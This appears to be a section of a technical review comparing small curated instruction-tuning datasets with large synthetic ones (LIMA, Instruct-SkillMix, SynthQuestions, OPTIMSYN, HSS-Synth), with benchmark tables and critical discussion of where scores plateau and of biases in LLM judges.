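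## Small selected datasets against large ones

Most of the experiments so far measure how models change as a dataset grows. Some researchers think size is the wrong thing to compare, because a few thousand well-chosen examples may train a better model than a million ordinary ones.

### A thousand examples

In the best-known case, *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from websites, mostly highly rated Stack Exchange answers and wikiHow how-to articles, wrote 200, and took 50 from Super-Natural Instructions. The requests varied widely, but the researchers chose and edited the responses to sound like one helpful assistant. People wrote nearly all of the requests and responses.

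Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 synthetic examples, and they tended to prefer LIMA. They also rated LIMA's replies equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43% of 300 prompts. The comparison with Alpaca doesn't show that fewer examples are better, because the two datasets differ in more than size. Alpaca's responses are short, and the workers also preferred LIMA's replies to those of text-davinci-003, the model that generated Alpaca's data.

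Smaller experiments with LLaMA 7B separated the possible causes. ChatGPT graded the replies for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples each, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. The filtered Stack Exchange set also did better than wikiHow, whose answers are good but whose questions all begin with "how to". Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold made no difference. (The researchers picked the highest-scoring questions first, so their larger sets probably contained slightly weaker material.)

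Zhou and colleagues explain this with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis: a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it which format to use when it talks to people, which takes few examples. When LIMA was trained without any example conversations, 15 of its 42 replies in ten test conversations failed. After the researchers added 30 example conversations to the training set, 1 of 46 replies failed.

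That is good evidence about format, but it doesn't show whether a thousand examples are enough for anything else. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared LIMA's set with 1,000 examples written for a particular task, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The task-specific examples worked far better on both tasks. Yet GPT-4o, used as a judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's mathematics replies, even though many were wrong. Relying on a model's judgment, as LIMA's test of quantity did, would have led to the mistaken conclusion that LIMA's examples worked better for mathematics.

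### Pairs of skills

*LIMA* acknowledges that writing such examples takes a great deal of effort and is hard to scale up. *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX* (Kaur, Park and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to produce a small, high-quality set instead.

GPT-4 Turbo first listed topics that people ask chatbots about. For each topic it listed the skills that a good answer requires, along with common types of request. A program then drew two skills and a type of request at random, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote an instruction that needed both skills and a response to it. "Critical thinking and communication" with "literature and language skills" produced a request from an English teacher planning a unit on American literature. The same first skill with "virtual and system design" produced one from an IT manager building an online workspace. A list of 500 skills gives

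500 × 499 / 2 ≈ 125,000

possible pairs, so a set of 4,000 examples rarely repeats one.

The method uses no seed examples. The 4,000 examples cost just under $570, or about 14 cents each. That is seven times the price of an example in Unnatural Instructions, but the total was still low because the set was so small.

The researchers trained five students on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples. These are their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

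| Student | 1,000 examples | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.8 | 36.5 | 42.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.3 | 36.2 | 36.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39.6 | 36.2 | 40.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 22.7 | 22.8 | 23.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 13.8 | 15.8 | 13.9 |

The best of these scores is higher than the 40.5 scored by Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model of the time. Mistral-7B scored only 8.6 after training on all 52,002 Alpaca instructions with responses from GPT-4.

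Kaur and colleagues report that improvement stops at 4,000 examples, but their figures suggest that the stopping point varies by student. Four of the students gained almost nothing after the first 1,000, while Llama-3-8B gained 6 points from the last doubling and may not have finished improving. They explain the plateau by the student's win rate against GPT-4, which was approaching 50% on new requests from the same pipeline, after which the student began to overfit. At that point the judge hardly distinguishes the student's replies from its teacher's, so further imitation can add little to the score. In one run with an earlier version of the data, Mistral-7B beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers 82% of the time before the correction for length and 53% after it. A model with 7 billion parameters had surely not overtaken GPT-4 Turbo, so the run is better evidence about the judge than about the student.

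### Better instructions or newer answers

The gap between Alpaca's 8.6 and the 38.3 for 1,000 Instruct-SkillMix examples has at least two causes, one of which is that the Alpaca responses came from a version of GPT-4 a year older. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo answer 1,000 random instructions from existing sets, and trained Mistral-7B on the results.

| Instructions | Responses | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 |
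|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-4, March 2023 | 52,002 | 8.6 |
| Alpaca, random sample | GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 | 23.5 |
| ShareGPT users, random sample | GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 | 26.0 |
| Instruct-SkillMix | GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 | 38.3 |

About half of the 30-point gap disappears when GPT-4 Turbo answers Alpaca's own instructions, and the rest comes from the instructions themselves. Instruct-SkillMix's synthetic instructions beat those of real users by 12 points, but Ma and colleagues found that real users' requests beat Magpie's synthetic ones. The two results are consistent if models learn more from demanding instructions. Every Instruct-SkillMix request describes a situation with several requirements, whereas Magpie's requests are whatever a typical user might type, and a random ShareGPT request may be just as ordinary.

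The size of the advantage depends on the teacher. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher, Instruct-SkillMix led the ShareGPT sample by only 6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and trailed slightly on MT-Bench. The GPT judge may give higher scores to text from GPT models, though the students ranked in roughly the same order when Claude 3 Opus was the judge.

The method achieved very little on tests with a correct answer. Llama-3-8B scored 62.1 on MMLU before fine-tuning and 61.7 after training on the 4,000 examples. Its GSM8K score rose from 50.0 to 51.1, while Meta's own tuned version scored 76.1. Mistral-7B's GSM8K score fell as the set grew, from 38.0 to 35.1, then 33.7 and 31.8. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that "our results look stronger on paper than they actually are".

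### One careless answer in five

A small dataset can tolerate few bad examples. The researchers made two versions of a set of 2,000 responses, having the teacher model rewrite 20% of them as single paragraphs in one version and as deliberately sloppy answers in the other. One sloppy answer advised someone preparing a job-interview presentation to "just keep it vague".

Short answers lowered Mistral-7B's score from 36.2 to 31.6, and sloppy ones lowered it to 24.6. If the student had simply learned to be sloppy a fifth of the time, and lost every comparison when it was, its score would have been

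36.2 × 0.8 ≈ 29.

The damage was therefore somewhat worse than proportional. In the earlier version of the data, which took its skills from existing datasets, sloppy answers cut the score from 31.6 to 0.8. That drop is hard to believe, because the same student lost only 4 points on WildBench, another comparison by a GPT judge, scored from −100 to 100. The student's WildBench score is also identical to the one listed for the newer version, so one of the figures is probably an error.

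Wrong solutions did far less harm than sloppy answers in the mathematics experiment by Toshniwal and colleagues, but the datasets there were much larger, and wrong solutions still look careful. Sloppy answers share a style, which a student model picks up faster than anything else.

Kaur and colleagues suggest that careless workers are one reason crowdsourced instruction data have been disappointing. They also conclude that synthetic data can be much more effective than human data, but models wrote the responses in every dataset they used for training, so they did not test this comparison.

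### A million instructions from web pages

In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also aimed for quality, but combined it with volume. They gathered 1.92 million conversations from seven collections and reduced them to 690,000 distinct instructions. A Llama 3 model checked each instruction against seven criteria, such as whether it asks for something specific and whether it needs problem-solving. Only 29,000 met all seven.

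The researchers used these as examples for creating new ones. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a web page and had it invent a possible reader of the page and a reason for that reader to ask for help. The model then wrote the request. For a medical abstract on thyroid samples, for example, it invented a researcher who wants to design a diagnostic test. The filtered set, SynthQuestions, had a million instructions.

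On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B kept improving as the dataset grew, from 15.6 with 100,000 examples to 18.9 with a million, the largest set tested. That is about 1 point per doubling. Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.3, 17.9 and 18.2 with 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 examples. Each score has a standard error of about 1.1, so Qwen2.5-7B may not have improved at all.

Training on the 29,000 selected human instructions brought Llama-3-8B to 16.8. On the SynthQuestions curve, that score corresponds to about 225,000 examples, so one selected human instruction was worth roughly eight synthetic ones, assuming the same model answered both. This estimate is rough because the difference between 15.6 and 16.8 is no larger than the error of a single score.

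A gain of 3 points from 900,000 more examples looks poor compared with Instruct-SkillMix, but the comparison comes out differently on mathematics scores. All the results below are for Llama-3-8B.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct-SkillMix, 1,000 | 27.8 | 51.3 |
| Instruct-SkillMix, 4,000 | 42.8 | 51.1 |
| SynthQuestions, 100,000 | 15.6 | 58.3 |
| SynthQuestions, 1,000,000 | 18.9 | 70.5 |

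The two teams may have run GSM8K differently, since Meta's tuned model gets 76.1 in one paper and 80.6 in the other. But the rise from 58.3 to 70.5 is within a single paper. It is 3.7 points per doubling, almost four times the rate on AlpacaEval 2 with the same data and student.

The subject matter of the web pages had a similar effect. When Zhu and colleagues left out pages on mathematics and code, keeping 100,000 examples, scores fell by 8 points on GSM8K but only 0.1 on AlpacaEval 2. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge compares chatbot replies and is unlikely to notice gaps in the training data if the replies read well. When the researchers dropped the web pages and had a larger Llama model write new instructions from human examples, scores fell by at least 13 points on GSM8K and about 5 on AlpacaEval 2.

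### A medical dataset that stopped helping

A more direct way to select examples is to estimate how much each one helps a particular student. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPTIMSYN*, do this for synthetic questions about medicine and the humanities. One model reads a document and writes guidelines for a good question about it. A teacher, Qwen3-235B, follows the guidelines to write one question and answer. The new example z then gets a score for its influence on a validation question v:

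Influence(z, v) = Σ ηᵢ · cos(∇ℓ(v; θᵢ), Γ(z; θᵢ)).

Here θᵢ are the student's weights after the i-th pass through the data, and ηᵢ is the learning rate. ∇ℓ(v) is the direction in which the student's error on v rises fastest, and training on z moves the weights opposite to Γ(z). A high cosine therefore means learning from z also reduces the error on v. The model that writes the guidelines is trained with reinforcement learning to produce examples with high scores.

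The researchers drew random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 examples and trained a student on each. Among subsets of the same size, the average influence score accounted for a little over half of the variation in accuracy.

They then varied the size of the medical set. On most tests, the 8-billion-parameter student, Qwen3-8B-Base, improved until the set reached about 25,000 to 30,000 examples, and was no better or slightly worse at 40,000. The 14-billion-parameter student did best overall at 40,000, the largest size, though it peaked earlier on some tests, such as HealthBench. Fan and colleagues conclude that small models stop improving at smaller dataset sizes. Qin and colleagues had also found that their smallest student gained least from each increase in data.

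The 8B student may also have peaked because the teacher ran out of new documents. The medical collection had 26,435 documents, and the teacher wrote one question per request. Unless the researchers added documents, any set much larger than 26,000 had to use some of them twice, and the peak falls almost exactly at that size. The extra questions still helped the larger student, but the 8B student might have kept improving with questions from new documents.

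The researchers' method has an advantage on MedQA because they computed influence from the test questions and then reported scores on the same test.

### Three plateaus in one dataset

In *HSS-Synth*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built about 237,000 examples on 14 subjects in the humanities and social sciences. They used instruction backtranslation to generate instructions from web documents, then had a model write a new answer to each instruction with the document provided. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on increasing fractions of the dataset and estimated where each of several abilities leveled off.

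| Ability | Before training | Full set | Levels off at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 77.1 | 76.8 | 23,000 examples |
| Writing | 32.0 | 60.0 | 46,000 |
| Emotional perception | 25.1 | 51.3 | 46,000 |
| Instruction following | 31.2 | 47.7 | 76,000 |

Peng and colleagues explain that fine-tuning adds few new facts, that the student already has the concepts it needs to write well and mainly has to adjust its style, and that following instructions precisely takes practice with many kinds of instructions. World knowledge did not improve, so its plateau did not follow an earlier gain.

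The plateau in instruction following depends on the dataset as well as the student model. Alibaba's own tuned version of the same base model scores 56.1, more than 8 points higher. A developer who saw the curve flatten at 76,000 examples could have concluded that the student had reached its limit, even though other training could still improve it. The fitted ceilings for fixed-source synthesis could be misread in the same way.

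Writing scores leveled off at 46,000 examples here, but most of the Instruct-SkillMix student models had stopped improving at chatbot requests by 1,000. The number of examples at which scores level off on one dataset therefore doesn't predict the number for another, even for similar abilities. For long programming and mathematics solutions, scores were still rising at hundreds of thousands of examples.

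### What selection can replace

Mistral-7B scored 11.1 on AlpacaEval 2 with 5,200 random Alpaca examples and 8.6 with all 52,002. The curve is flat or falling, so adding more of the same data would not bring the model to the 38.3 it scored with 1,000 better examples. In the curve a + b log N, selection raised a, and b was close to zero for both datasets. A small set was enough because AlpacaEval 2 mostly measures what a model can learn from few examples.

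On GSM8K, b was not close to zero, and 4,000 excellent general-purpose examples barely changed Llama-3-8B's score. Selection still matters there, since removing the mathematical web pages lowered the score by 8 points at a fixed dataset size, but even a well-selected dataset has to be large. A developer can give a model a pleasant conversational style with a few thousand examples for a few hundred dollars, but those examples won't teach it mathematics.

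Counting examples also makes the small datasets look smaller than they are. Zhu and colleagues put the average Alpaca example at 74 tokens, while LIMA's average about 750, so Alpaca has 52 times as many examples as LIMA but only about five times as much text.

Small selected datasets usually have to be drawn from a large pool. Zhu and colleagues kept about one instruction for every 66 conversations they gathered, and Peng and colleagues started with 30 million documents. Instruct-SkillMix avoided the need for a pool by designing its examples instead of searching for them. This worked because GPT-4 Turbo could already write a good answer to almost any request it invented.
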